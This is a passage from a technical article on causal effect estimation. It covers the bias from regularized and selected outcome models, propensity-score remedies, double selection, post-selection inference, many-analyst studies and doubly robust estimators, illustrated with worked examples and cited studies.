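The 2017 paper's remedy is to estimate the propensity score first and then add it to the outcome model as a variable. In the linear case, this variable is the treatment as predicted from the controls. If the ridge penalty doesn't apply to it, the bias in the formula above becomes zero, because the controls have no remaining linear relationship with the treatment once the predicted treatment is in the model. The penalty can still shrink the controls' coefficients, but the coefficient on the predicted treatment now absorbs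 the resulting confounding, instead of the coefficient on the treatment.

With the propensity score, BART can represent a complicated pattern using a few splits on the score instead of many along the diagonal. In the heart example, the modified model reduced bias from 0.27 to 0.14 and raised coverage from 65% to 95%.

Hahn and colleagues also developed a fuller version, the Bayesian causal forest. It uses one set of trees for the outcome without treatment, including the propensity score, and a second, more heavily regularized set for the treatment effect. They compared these methods in a simulation with five covariates, a nonlinear outcome and a constant effect of 3:

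| Outcome model | Error, 250 people | Coverage, 250 people | Error, 500 people | Coverage, 500 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate BART for treated and untreated | 1.48 | 3.5% | 1.11 | 3.5% |
| Standard BART | 0.84 | 42.5% | 0.31 | 79% |
| BART with propensity score | 0.54 | 78% | 0.24 | 91% |
| Bayesian causal forest | 0.26 | 94.5% | 0.20 | 94.5% |

The errors are root mean squared errors in the average effect. A constant effect favors a method that shrinks towards constant effects, but the ranking was the same when the effect varied between people. The gains were much smaller on the 7,700 datasets of a 2016 data analysis competition, whose organizers hadn't built in targeted selection. On those datasets, adding the propensity score to BART raised its coverage from 81% to 88%, still short of 95%.

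The two kinds of model can also disagree on real data. Hahn and colleagues used both standard BART and the causal forest to estimate how heavy smoking affects medical spending in a survey of 6,798 smokers. The two models' predictions of spending had a correlation of 0.98, but their estimates of individual effects had a correlation of only 0.70. For the average effect on the logarithm of spending, BART gave an interval of 0.05 to 0.25 and the causal forest gave 0.00 to 0.20. Only the BART interval excludes zero, a difference that would have been hard to detect from the predictions.

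The repair depends on a good estimate of the propensity score. Analysts can at least check that estimate by ordinary cross-validation, because they observe everyone's actual treatment. The approach is still in use. *Horseshoe Forests for High-Dimensional Causal Survival Analysis* (Jacobs, van Wieringen and van der Pas, 2026) puts an estimated propensity score into a tree model for survival times.

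### Too much smoothing for an average

Flexible methods also have a setting that controls how smooth the fitted curve is. The amount of smoothing that best predicts individual outcomes is too much for estimating an average, even when there is only one confounder and the model always keeps it.

Suppose 1,000 untreated people are spread evenly over values of $X$ from 0 to 10, their mean outcome is $x^2$, and the noise has variance 1. To predict the outcome at some $x$, the analyst fits a straight line to everyone within a distance $h$ of it and reads off the height of the line at $x$. Because the true curve bends upwards, the prediction is too high by $h^2/3$ everywhere except near the two ends. About $200h$ people are within reach, so noise gives the prediction a variance of $1/(200h)$. The excess squared error is then

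$$\frac{h^4}{9} + \frac{1}{200h}$$

The first term is squared bias and the second is variance. Their sum is smallest at $h \approx 0.41$, where each prediction uses data from about 80 people. Bias then makes the prediction too high by 0.055, and noise adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.11. Accepting this bias to reduce the noise is sensible when predicting one person's outcome.

The plug-in estimator averages these predictions. Averaging over 1,000 people reduces the random error from 0.11 to about 0.03, because the noise mostly cancels. The bias has the same sign for nearly everyone, so it stays at about 0.055. If the outcomes of treated people follow a straight line, smoothing adds no bias on their side, and the whole 0.055 goes into the effect estimate. (If both curves bend the same way and get the same smoothing, the two biases cancel.)

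As the sample grows, the estimate gets closer to the truth, but its interval narrows faster and so becomes less likely to contain the truth. For any twice-differentiable curve, the bias is proportional to $h^2$ and the variance to $1/(nh)$. The best $h$ for prediction therefore shrinks like $n^{-1/5}$ and the bias like $n^{-2/5}$. The random error of an average shrinks faster, like $n^{-1/2}$, so the ratio of bias to random error grows like $n^{1/10}$. In the example, an interval that allows only for random error would contain the true untreated mean about 60% of the time with 1,000 people and about 20% of the time with 100,000.

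The direct remedy is undersmoothing, or smoothing less than is best for prediction. To bring the bias down to a tenth of the random error with 1,000 people, the analyst would need $h \approx 0.1$, or about 20 people per prediction. That more than triples the excess prediction error, so cross-validation would not select it. The analyst also can't use cross-validation to decide how far to undersmooth, because the right amount depends on the unknown curvature. Doubly robust estimators, which also use a propensity score, allow more smoothing.

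### Learned representations and the gender wage gap

When a neural network loses a confounder, the loss is harder to see. The network compresses a person's data into a short list of numbers, called a representation, and predicts from that. Every variable is in the input, but the representation can leave out what an analyst needs to adjust for. *Estimating Wage Disparities Using Foundation Models* (Vafa, Athey and Blei, 2024) studies this problem for the gap between men's and women's pay.

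They estimate the unexplained wage gap, which is the average difference in expected log wages between women and men with the same career history. If $A=1$ denotes women and $X$ denotes career history, the gap is the mean of $\mu_1(X)-\mu_0(X)$ over women. This is mathematically identical to the average effect of a treatment on the people who receive it, so the estimation problems are the same, even though they don't treat the gap as a causal effect.

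Let $\lambda$ be the representation of a history, and $\omega$ the odds that a person is a woman, given either the full history or only $\lambda$. Replacing the history with its representation changes the gap by

$$\text{OVB}(\lambda) = \frac{1}{P(A=1)}\,E\Big[(1-A)\,\big(\mu_0(\lambda)-\mu_0(X)\big)\big(\omega(\lambda)-\omega(X)\big)\Big]$$

Since $1-A$ is zero for women, the average is over men only. The first difference is the representation's error about pay, and the second is its error about gender. The bias is a covariance of the two errors. The representation can therefore lose information about either pay or gender without causing bias, as long as the lost information is unrelated to the other.

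For example, suppose two careers are equally common. Women make up 80% of the first and 20% of the second, and the second pays everyone 0.2 more in log wages. Men and women in the same career earn the same, so the true unexplained gap is zero. If the representation can't distinguish the careers, women's mean log wage is 0.04 above the first career's pay and men's is 0.16 above it. The estimated gap is −0.12, so women appear to earn about 11% less than men with the same history. Losing the distinction adds only 0.0064 to the squared error in predicting log wages.

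Vafa and colleagues work with CAREER, a neural network trained on 24 million resumes to predict a person's next job. Such a model is called a foundation model, because researchers train it once on a large general dataset and then adjust it, or fine-tune it, on a smaller one for a particular task. The standard procedure would fine-tune CAREER to predict wages. They propose three alternatives:

- Multi-task fine-tuning trains the representation to predict wages and gender at the same time, with a weight that sets the balance between them.
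- Projection fine-tuning alternates between the two tasks, which removes the need to choose a weight.
- Difference-based fine-tuning first predicts wages and gender separately from the history, then trains a new representation to explain how the wage errors vary with the gender errors. This targets the gap itself, which may follow a simpler pattern than wages do.

To test these methods against a known answer, they used a much larger network to generate artificial genders and wages from real job histories. The 270 datasets varied in the true gap, the noise, and how much of the information that determined wages also determined gender. All three alternatives estimated the gap more accurately than standard fine-tuning, and their advantage was greatest when wages and gender depended on the same information. The formula predicts the greatest risk in that setting, but the setting also best suits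 a representation trained on both tasks.

A plug-in estimator that used only the wage model slightly outperformed a doubly robust one in these tests. Vafa and colleagues note that the doubly robust estimator has better guarantees in large samples but can be noisy when the propensity score is hard to estimate. So in their experiments, changing what the representation learned helped even without changing the estimator.

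They then turned to the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American families, using data from 1990 to 2019. The $R^2$ column gives the accuracy of each model's wage predictions on held-out data:

| Adjustment | Wage $R^2$ | Women's wages as a share of men's |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77.5% |
| Linear regression on summaries of the career | 0.428 | 88.6% |
| Multi-task fine-tuning | 0.468 | 90.7% |
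| Projection fine-tuning | 0.503 | 90.4% |
| Difference-based fine-tuning | – | 93.4% |

Standard fine-tuning predicted wages best, with an $R^2$ of 0.515, so the methods that reduce bias lost some predictive accuracy. Full histories explained more of the gap than the usual summaries, such as years of experience and current occupation. For example, the summaries don't distinguish managers who used to be computer scientists or engineering technicians from other managers. These former technical workers earn more than other managers, and 83% of them are men.

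The reported standard errors of 0.1 percentage points understate the uncertainty about how much of the gap history explains. They are calculated with the fine-tuned network held fixed, and estimates from the three methods differ by up to three points. Vafa and colleagues prefer the difference-based estimate because it scored best on a criterion aimed at the gap, though its lead over projection fine-tuning was small.

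Under their theory, the usual confidence intervals are valid only if the omitted-variable bias from the representation shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$, a rate that prediction-optimal smoothing fails to reach. A more detailed representation reduces this bias but makes wages and gender harder to model from a small survey.

### Selecting controls twice

For a linear model with many candidate controls, the simplest remedy is double selection. Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen (2012), in *Inference on Treatment Effects After Selection Amongst High-Dimensional Controls*, set out three steps:

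1. Use the lasso, or a similar method, to select the controls that predict the treatment.
2. Use it again to select the controls that predict the outcome, leaving the treatment out of the model.
3. Regress the outcome on the treatment and every control selected in either step, by ordinary least squares.

In the 500-person example, the coefficient of $X$ in the treatment equation is about 89 times its standard error, so the first step is certain to select $X$. The final regression then gives the right answer on average, with the correct standard error of 0.089.

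When controls are selected using both the outcome and treatment equations, a confounder is missed only if its coefficients in both are small. With $p$ candidate controls and $n$ observations, the lasso can miss coefficients up to roughly $\sqrt{\log p / n}$. The bias from a missed confounder is proportional to the product of its two coefficients, so it is at most of order $\log p/n$, which is small compared with a standard error of order $1/\sqrt n$. When controls are selected using the outcome equation alone, a missed confounder can have a large coefficient in the treatment equation, so the product needn't be small.

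Belloni and colleagues simulated both procedures 10,000 times. The single-selection estimates formed two separate humps instead of the bell curve that confidence intervals assume, while the double-selection estimates were close to a bell curve. In their *Supplementary Appendix for "Inference on Treatment Effects After Selection Amongst High-Dimensional Controls"* (2013), they add that single selection is more precise when a control affects the treatment and has exactly zero effect on the outcome. It becomes unreliable when the effect on the outcome is small but not zero, and an analyst can't tell these two cases apart.

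They also reexamined the claim by the economists John Donohue and Steven Levitt that legalized abortion reduced crime in the United States. The original analysis used eight controls. Double selection kept eight to fourteen from a larger set, depending on the type of crime, and the most important was each state's initial abortion rate. With these controls, the estimated effect became too imprecise to support a conclusion. The original precision therefore depended on leaving out a variable closely tied to the treatment, though this doesn't refute the claim.

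Other methods combine the two selections. Ertefaie, Asgharian and Stephens (2013), in *Variable Selection in Causal Inference Using Penalization*, give each variable one shared coefficient for both the treatment and outcome models, so that a strong link to either can keep it in. They put a heavier penalty on variables weakly linked to the outcome, to limit how many variables that affect only the treatment are selected.

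Double selection relies on sparsity, the assumption that a few of the candidate controls are enough to remove the confounding. Even when this holds, the guarantee is only for large samples, and 10,000 observations can be too few. Wüthrich and Zhu (2019), in *Omitted variable bias of Lasso-based inference methods*, found substantial bias in simulations with that many observations, 4,000 candidate controls and only five that mattered. With $n$ observations and $p$ candidate controls, if $k$ confounders matter and both steps miss them all, the bias can reach the order of $k\log p/n$, or $k\log p/\sqrt n$ relative to the standard error. In these simulations, the latter is 0.41 times a constant that the standard theory does not specify.

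Both steps are most likely to miss a control that varies little, such as an indicator for a rare category. Rescaling the control doesn't help, because its coefficient changes in proportion. Wüthrich and Zhu also drew subsamples from two large real datasets, one on retirement savings plans and one on racial gaps in test scores, and compared the estimates with those from the full data. The biases were substantial even with many more people than controls, and they changed considerably with the size of the lasso penalty. Using a smaller penalty than the theory recommends did not reliably fix the problem.

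They advise analysts to rerun double selection with larger penalties, trusting the result more if it barely changes, and to add controls that subject knowledge suggests, whether or not the lasso selects them. When there are fewer controls than people, an analyst can skip selection and include every control. In their simulations, ordinary least squares with every control gave unbiased estimates. With standard errors designed for large numbers of controls, its confidence intervals had accurate coverage but were somewhat wider.

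## What happens to reported effect sizes

An analyst who drops confounders or shrinks their coefficients usually gets a narrower interval around a shifted estimate. The shift can go in either direction, and readers can rarely tell which from the published numbers, so they can't allow for it by simply treating every published effect as an upper limit.

### Toward zero or toward the raw difference

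A penalty on the treatment's own coefficient pulls the effect estimate toward zero. In a large randomized trial, where confounding is not a concern, a penalty that multiplies this coefficient by 0.8 turns an effect of 10 into an estimate of 8. If the lasso drops the treatment, or a decision tree never splits on it, the plug-in estimate is zero.

A lost confounder pulls the estimate toward the raw difference instead. In the transplant example, halving the confounder's coefficient brought back half the confounding.

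Heavy regularization pulls the estimated effect toward a value that depends on how the outcome model is set up. If the analyst fits one model to everybody and penalizes every coefficient, the estimate approaches zero. If the analyst fits separate models to treated and untreated people, there is no treatment coefficient to shrink. Each model's predictions instead approach its own group's mean, so the estimate approaches the raw difference between the two group means.

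A moderate penalty on every coefficient causes both errors at once. In the 500-person example from the previous section, the confounder $X$ has a coefficient of 0.15 and is almost a copy of the treatment. If both variables are rescaled to variance 1 and both coefficients are given a ridge penalty of 44, the estimated effect is on average $0.61\,t + 0.026$, where $t$ is the true effect. The first term is the true effect after shrinkage, and the second is confounding bias that the penalty reintroduces.

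| True effect | Estimate without adjustment | Penalized estimate | Error of penalized estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | −0.03 | −0.035 | +0.065 |
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.026 | +0.026 |
| 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.086 | −0.014 |
| 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.207 | −0.093 |

The same penalty overstates a positive effect smaller than about 0.065 and understates a larger one. A squared penalty is lowest when two nearly interchangeable variables split their combined effect equally, so it moves weight from the larger coefficient to the smaller. When the true effect is 0.30, the coefficient of $X$ doubles to 0.31 because the model attributes part of the treatment's effect to $X$. A reader could correct the error with the formula only if they knew the true coefficient of $X$, which the analyst failed to estimate well.

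Researchers can sometimes use subject knowledge to determine the direction of the bias. If doctors give a helpful drug to the sickest patients, shrinkage and omitted confounders both lead to underestimates of the benefit, as in the first row of the table. The direction is harder to determine for gender pay gaps. The raw gap is usually larger than the adjusted one, so omitting a wage determinant tends to exaggerate the gap, while a penalty on the gender coefficient reduces it.

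With several confounders, the estimate tends to move toward the raw difference, but it doesn't always. If one confounder biases the raw estimate upwards by 0.3 and another biases it downwards by 0.3, the biases cancel and the raw estimate is correct. Dropping only one of the two from the model produces an error of 0.3.

### Why the interval is too narrow

A standard 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error taken from the final regression. This calculation is valid if the analyst chose the regression before seeing the data. If the analyst used the data to choose it, a different sample might have led to a different regression, and the standard error doesn't account for this variation.

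In the 500-person example, a 5% significance test drops $X$ in 87% of samples, and the estimated effect is then 0.07 too high on average. In the other 13%, the analyst runs the correct regression, but the estimate is 0.13 too low on average. This is because the test tends to keep $X$ when chance has inflated its coefficient, and the regression then attributes too much of the outcome to $X$ and too little to the treatment. Across all samples, the 95% interval contains the true effect only about 19% of the time.

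That figure depends heavily on the true coefficient of $X$:

| True coefficient of $X$ | Samples in which the test keeps $X$ | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 91% |
| 0.15 | 13% | 19% |
| 0.30 | 37% | 34% |
| 0.60 | 90% | 88% |
| 1.00 | 100% | 95% |

Selection does little harm when $X$ is irrelevant or when it matters so much that the test always keeps it. It does more harm when the coefficient is between these extremes, and a larger sample only shifts that range toward zero. With 50,000 people, coverage is fine at a coefficient of 0.15 but is again 19% at 0.015.

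An analyst who knew the true coefficient of $X$ could correct the interval. But the estimated coefficient has a standard error of 0.18, so the data are barely enough to tell apart the first three rows of the table, where coverage ranges from 19% to 91%.

In *Can one estimate the conditional distribution of post-model-selection estimators?* (2006), Hannes Leeb and Benedikt Pötscher prove that this obstacle is general. After model selection, the distribution of an estimate depends on the unknown coefficients. For any one set of coefficients, an analyst with enough data can estimate that distribution accurately. But at every large sample size, there are other coefficients for which the estimated distribution is badly wrong, with a probability that doesn't shrink to zero as the sample grows. These coefficients lie within a distance of order $1/\sqrt n$ of each other, which is about the smallest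 difference that $n$ observations can detect.

The proof covers selection by significance tests and by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a standard score that rewards fit and penalizes each extra coefficient. It also covers resampling methods such as the bootstrap, which analysts often use when they doubt a formula for the standard error. That paper concerns the estimator's distribution among samples that lead to the same selected model. A companion paper, *Can One Estimate The Unconditional Distribution of Post-Model-Selection Estimators?* (2007), proves a similar result for the distribution across all samples.

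Some selection criteria are consistent, meaning that with enough data they almost certainly pick the smallest correct model. *Model Selection and Inference* (Leeb and Pötscher, 2005) calls it a myth that such selection is harmless in large samples. With certain consistent criteria, the ordinary confidence interval does reach its nominal coverage for any fixed set of coefficients as the sample grows. But *Confidence Sets Based on Sparse Estimators Are Necessarily Large* (2007) notes that its coverage under the least favorable coefficients falls to zero. A consistent criterion requires stronger evidence to keep a variable, so it can drop confounders whose omission biases the estimate by many standard errors.

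Valid intervals are still possible. In the example, the regression that always includes $X$ gives one, and in a large randomized trial, dropping a control hardly changes the estimate.

Selecting the model on one half of the sample and estimating the effect on the other half solves only part of the problem. It removes the error that arises when the test keeps $X$ because chance inflated its coefficient. But when the analyst drops $X$ based on the first half, the estimate from the second half is still 0.07 too high.

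### Equal accuracy, different effects

Selection matters partly because models that predict well can disagree about the effect. Suppose 10% of a population belongs to a group in which only one person in 1,000 gets the treatment. Two outcome models make the same predictions except for this group's outcomes under treatment, where they differ by 5, so their estimates of the average effect differ by 0.5. In a sample of 1,000 people, there is a 90% chance that nobody in the group got the treatment, in which case the two models fit the data identically.

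*Two Layers of Instability in Causal Estimation* (Bellot, 2026) uses a continuous version of this example to separate two sources of instability. One is the estimation problem itself. When some people have a very small chance of treatment, two almost identical data distributions can correspond to very different effects, whichever estimator is used. The possible difference grows in proportion to one over the smallest propensity. James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov had already shown this in the 1990s.

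Bellot's new result concerns the other source, selecting one model and reporting the effect it implies. The theorem assumes a very flexible class of models and imperfect overlap. Under these conditions, at some data distributions, an arbitrarily small change in the distribution shifts the reported effect by at least some fixed amount. In the example above, a tiny change in the data could change which model is selected and move the estimate by 0.5.

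Bellot treats outcome regression as an example of this practice. The analyst picks the outcome model with, for example, the lowest squared error, then uses it to estimate the effect. This criterion doesn't measure how much the candidate models' effect estimates differ, so it doesn't penalize switching to a model that gives a very different estimate. Bellot also includes inverse probability weighting and doubly robust estimators, because they too rely on a single fitted version of each nuisance model.

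The alternative is to average the effects over all plausible models, weighted by how plausible each is given the data. Suppose two models imply effects of 0 and 0.5, and a small change in the data shifts their weights from 51% and 49% to 49% and 51%. The effect under the more plausible model jumps from 0 to 0.5, while the weighted average moves only from 0.245 to 0.255. Bellot proves that such averages, and medians, change smoothly with the data.

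A smooth estimate can still be wrong. If either of the two models is correct, the average is off by about 0.25, and Bellot acknowledges that a poor choice of starting weights gives a "stably wrong" answer. The theorem shows that jumps can occur, but not how often they do in real studies. Bellot notes that the selected model and the average give nearly the same answer in well-behaved parametric models with plenty of data. If an analyst fixes the form of an ordinary linear regression in advance, its estimates change smoothly with the data as long as its variables are not redundant. Jumps become a practical concern when an analyst uses the data to choose between distinct models, as in predictive selection.

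### The Swiss pay gap under 180 analyses

The largest demonstration on real data is *The Gender Pay Gap Revisited with Big Data* (Strittmatter and Wunsch, 2021), which estimated the unexplained gap between women's and men's pay. It used a 2016 survey of about 37,000 Swiss employers with records on 1.7 million employees, nearly a third of all employees in the country. Vafa, Athey and Blei later estimated this kind of gap with neural networks.

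The standard method in this field is the Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition. The analyst fits a linear wage regression to men only, uses it to predict what each woman would earn if employers paid her like a man, and subtracts the average prediction from women's average wage. This is a plug-in estimate of the average effect among women. The analyst needs a model only for the men, because the women's own wages are in the data.

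Strittmatter and Wunsch kept the list of wage determinants constant, including age, education, occupation, industry, rank and working hours. They varied three other choices, separately for the private and public sectors:

- Who counts as comparable: five rules, from nearly everyone to only those women for whom the data contain a man with the same value of every characteristic.
- How flexibly the determinants enter the models: a standard specification with up to 117 control variables, a full one with up to 615 that adds curves and interactions, and a version in which the lasso selects from the full set.
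- The estimator: a regression with an indicator for women, Blinder–Oaxaca, inverse probability weighting, a doubly robust estimator, and two forms of matching, which compare each woman with similar men.

Together these choices give 5 × 3 × 6 × 2 = 180 estimates. The starting point was Blinder–Oaxaca with the standard specification and no restriction on who is comparable. Strittmatter and Wunsch then made one change at a time until they reached the analysis they recommend. The table gives each reduction as a share of the starting estimate:

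| Step | Private sector | Public sector |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate of the unexplained gap | 7.7% | 6.4% |
| Keep only women with comparable men | −5% | −4% |
| Use the full specification | −5% | −19% |
| Use matching instead of the wage regression | −13% | −26% |
| Final estimate of the unexplained gap | 6.0% | 3.2% |
| Total reduction | −23% | −50% |

The comparability restriction in this sequence keeps only women for whom there is a man with the same values of the most important wage determinants. It excludes 39% of women in the private sector and 20% in the public sector, but accounts for only a small part of the total reduction. It also changes the question, since the estimate no longer covers the excluded women, and nobody can tell from these data how their pay compares with that of similar men. Under the strictest rule, 89% of women in the private sector and 70% in the public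 sector have no comparable man, and the Blinder–Oaxaca estimates fall by about 26%.

The next step changes only the form of the outcome model. It accounts for about a fifth of the total reduction in the private sector and about two fifths in the public sector, where it changed the estimated gap by 19%. Its effect on predictions was much smaller. Strittmatter and Wunsch report that the predictive power of the three specifications "does not differ strongly", though the full one was systematically a little better than the standard one. The lasso version used far fewer variables than the full one but predicted about as well and gave similar estimates.

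The matching step also concerns the outcome model, though less obviously. Both methods start from the same average wage for women, apart from a few women whom matching leaves out, so they can differ only in their estimates of what comparable men earn. On that reading, model form accounts for 18 of the 23 points in the private sector and 45 of the roughly 50 in the public sector.

Strittmatter and Wunsch attribute the matching difference to pay gaps that vary between women in ways the regression can't represent. Their other results leave some doubt about this, because weighting, matching and the doubly robust estimator should all agree when the propensity score is correct and data are ample, but they didn't. The doubly robust estimator, which uses a propensity score to correct errors in the wage regression, gave estimates close to Blinder–Oaxaca's. In the public sector, inverse probability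 weighting mostly gave larger gaps than Blinder–Oaxaca, by 5% to 24%. The matching step is therefore the largest and the least certain, and since nobody knows the true gap, the lowest estimate isn't necessarily the best.

The direction of the changes fits the earlier argument, because a cruder adjustment tends to leave the estimate closer to the raw gap (18.6% in the private sector and 13.9% in the public sector). The simplest method, a regression with one indicator for women, gave estimates 8% to 18% higher than Blinder–Oaxaca did on the same sample. Strittmatter and Wunsch used double selection for the lasso version of that regression to avoid dropping wage determinants closely tied to gender.

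Even a perfect estimate of the unexplained gap wouldn't measure discrimination. The data don't include actual work experience or information about children, and discrimination may already have influenced women's education or occupation.

### Twenty model sets and 29 teams

When a treatment varies over time, an analyst has to choose several models, including the outcome model. The parametric g-formula extends the plug-in estimator to this case. The analyst fits a model for every variable that changes from year to year, including the exposure, and uses the models to simulate the cohort forward, once without an intervention and once with one.

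Lu, Picciotto and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating natural course performance in parametric g-formula*, applied the method to 9,288 workers at a Detroit car plant to estimate how a limit on exposure to metalworking fluid would have changed deaths from cardiovascular disease. They tried 20 sets of models with the same variables in the same order, differing only in mathematical form. For each set, they simulated the cohort without the limit and checked how closely every variable matched the real records over the years.

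In 17 of the 20 sets, the simulated deaths matched the real ones well, but the estimated risk ratio at age 60 ranged from 0.92 to 1.04, or from 8% fewer deaths under the limit to 4% more. Among the sets that reproduced all the variables well, the range was only 0.96 to 0.98. A good match for the outcome was therefore weak evidence that the rest of the simulation was accurate. In one of the worst sets, the simulated deaths were close to the real ones, but the simulated exposure was far too low, so the limit would have applied to too few workers.

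Much of this spread probably comes from the models for exposure and other variables, since most sets reproduced the outcome. Lu and colleagues didn't vary one model at a time, so the outcome model's share is unknown. A set can also match average deaths even if its outcome model is wrong about deaths at lower exposure. The best sets fell within a narrow range, but they could agree and still be inaccurate.

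AIC, a conventional score for comparing models, would have been a poor guide here, because the set of models with the lowest total AIC had the worst overall match to the records. Lu and colleagues graded the matches by eye. They acknowledge that this is subjective, but they found no better numerical criterion.

Different analysts also make different choices. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams the same records on 2,053 professional soccer players and 3,147 referees. They asked the teams whether referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned than to light-skinned players. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive relationship and nine didn't. The teams' expertise, their prior beliefs and their colleagues' ratings of each analysis explained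 little of the variation.

This range is much wider than in the other two studies, but less of it comes from the form of an outcome model. The 29 teams used different statistical methods and 21 different combinations of control variables. They could also interpret the question differently and get different, correct answers. For example, one team could estimate the overall difference in red cards between dark-skinned and light-skinned players, while another estimated the same difference among players in the same position with the same playing time. Silberzahn and colleagues add that the data can't identify causal relations. The study is good evidence that one team's interval understates the uncertainty about the answer, but it doesn't estimate how much of that uncertainty comes from an outcome model.

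The same limit applies to a larger project published in 2026, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*. For each of 100 published studies, at least five analysts independently reanalyzed the original data to test one claim. Only 34% of the reanalyses matched the original result within a set tolerance, but that figure combines every kind of analytical choice.

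### What a report should show

A reader can judge how much an effect estimate depends on the selected model if the analyst reports all the candidate models, the estimate and interval under each, and the rule for choosing between them. The 500-person example shows what this adds. Suppose the true effect is 0.10 and each method returns its average estimate:

| Candidate model | Expected squared prediction error | Estimated effect | Standard 95% interval |
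|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment only | 1.0033 | 0.171 | 0.128 to 0.213 |
| Treatment and $X$ | 1.0040 | 0.100 | −0.075 to 0.275 |
| Treatment and $X$, ridge penalty on both | 1.0022 | 0.086 | none |

An analyst who compared the first two by prediction error and published only the better predictor would report a precise effect of 0.171, with an interval that excludes the truth. The full table shows that the precision comes from leaving out $X$, and that the prediction errors are too close to justify leaving it out. The best predictor isn't always far off, since the ridge estimate happens to be close to the truth here, but the same penalty would underestimate a true effect of 0.30 by nearly a third.

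When there are many candidate models, the analyst can plot the estimates from every defensible specification, an approach called a specification curve or multiverse analysis. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data* reports that Silberzahn and colleagues recommend this where recruiting many teams isn't feasible. The Max Planck Institute's *Felix Rusche contributed as an analyst to a large-scale international replication study* (2026) similarly concludes from the project on 100 studies that researchers should show the range of plausible alternatives.

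The spread of such estimates isn't a confidence interval. The estimates may agree closely and all be wrong if every specification leaves out the same confounder, and including models that clearly fail will exaggerate the uncertainty. Lu and colleagues would reject a set of models that reproduces the records poorly, or present it with strong caveats if nothing better is available. Hansen, in *Challenges for Econometric Model Selection*, argues more generally that analysts should judge models by how well they serve their purpose instead of by their fit, and should account for model uncertainty in their inferences.

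Without a selection rule, an analyst can pick the most striking of 20 estimates. In the car plant study, the largest reduction in deaths at age 60, a risk ratio of 0.92, came from a set that simulated exposure only moderately well. Lu and colleagues reviewed 86 earlier applications of the g-formula and found that few had a plan for choosing models in advance. Only 29% reported how well the simulation matched the records for every variable at every time point. Fixing the rule before seeing any effect estimates prevents this kind of picking, but selecting on prediction error can still produce a model that gets the effect wrong.

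## Estimators that also model who gets the treatment

Even if an analyst fixes the selection rule in advance and reports every candidate model, the plug-in estimate will still contain the chosen outcome model's errors. A different estimator can remove some of those errors. It uses the propensity score to weight the outcome model's residuals, which are the gaps between recorded outcomes and predictions.

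### Correcting the plug-in estimate with residuals

The augmented inverse-probability-weighted estimator has three parts:

$$\hat\tau_{DR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i\big[\hat m(1,x_i)-\hat m(0,x_i)\big] + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i\frac{A_i\,[Y_i-\hat m(1,x_i)]}{\hat\pi(x_i)} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i\frac{(1-A_i)\,[Y_i-\hat m(0,x_i)]}{1-\hat\pi(x_i)}$$

The first sum is the plug-in estimate. The second applies inverse probability weighting to the residuals of the treated to estimate how far the predictions under treatment fall short, on average, across the whole population. The third does the same for the predictions without treatment.

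Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, trace this correction to survey statisticians in the 1970s, who knew each person's chance of selection because they had designed the survey. If the outcome model is correct, the residuals average to zero whatever the weights are. If the propensity score is correct, the weighted residuals estimate the plug-in's bias with the sign reversed. The estimate therefore approaches the truth if either model is correct, which is why statisticians call the estimator doubly robust.

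In the transplant data, halving the confounder's coefficient made the operation appear to add 5.5 percentage points to the risk of death. Adding the weighted residuals to that estimate, with the observed treatment shares as propensity scores, brings it back to exactly zero.

The correction also works on Model B, which predicted well but got the average effect wrong by −0.5. Its predictions are 1 too high for untreated people with $X=1$, who are 1% of the data. Since 98% of people with $X=1$ get the treatment, each of these untreated people has a weight of 1/0.02 = 50. Their residuals average −1, so the correction lowers the mean untreated outcome by 0.01 × 50 × 1 = 0.5, which removes the whole error. The result depends on the share of people with $X=1$ whom the propensity model expects to go untreated:

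| Estimated untreated share | Weight | Correction to the effect | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (correct) | 50 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 4% | 25 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1% | 100 | +1 | +0.5 |
| 0.2% | 500 | +5 | +4.5 |

Overestimating the small probability leaves part of the plug-in's error in place. Underestimating it overcorrects, and the resulting error has no upper limit.

Even with the correct weights, the correction adds noise. In a sample of 1,000, it relies on about ten untreated people with $X=1$. If the noise variance is 1, the standard error is about 0.23, ignoring variation in the true effects. This is still better than a bias of 0.5, and the wide interval reflects how little information the data contain about these people.

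### Why the bias is a product

Take one arm first, and treat both fitted models as fixed. The plug-in part is too high by $d_1(x)$ for people with measured variables $x$. A share $\pi(x)$ of them got the treatment, and the estimator divides their residuals by $\hat\pi(x)$, so the correction averages $-d_1(x)\,\pi(x)/\hat\pi(x)$. The two add up to

$$d_1(x)\left(1-\frac{\pi(x)}{\hat\pi(x)}\right) = d_1(x)\,\frac{\hat\pi(x)-\pi(x)}{\hat\pi(x)}$$

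Doing the same for the untreated arm and subtracting gives the bias of the estimated effect:

$$\text{bias}(\hat\tau_{DR}) = E\left[(\hat\pi-\pi)\left(\frac{d_1}{\hat\pi}+\frac{d_0}{1-\hat\pi}\right)\right]$$

The plug-in's bias is $E[d_1-d_0]$, which is linear in the outcome error. For the estimators in this section, the bias multiplies each outcome error by a propensity error. If the outcome model is 0.2 too high under treatment and the propensity score is 10% above its true value, that arm contributes a bias of about 0.018, compared with 0.2 for the plug-in.

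Because the bias now depends on the product of the two models' errors, smoothing for prediction also conflicts less with smoothing for an average. With the outcome model alone, the bias shrank like $n^{-2/5}$, more slowly than the random error, which shrank like $n^{-1/2}$. If both models' errors shrink like $n^{-2/5}$, their product shrinks like $n^{-4/5}$, and the ordinary confidence interval becomes valid in large samples. Generally, both errors only need to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$.

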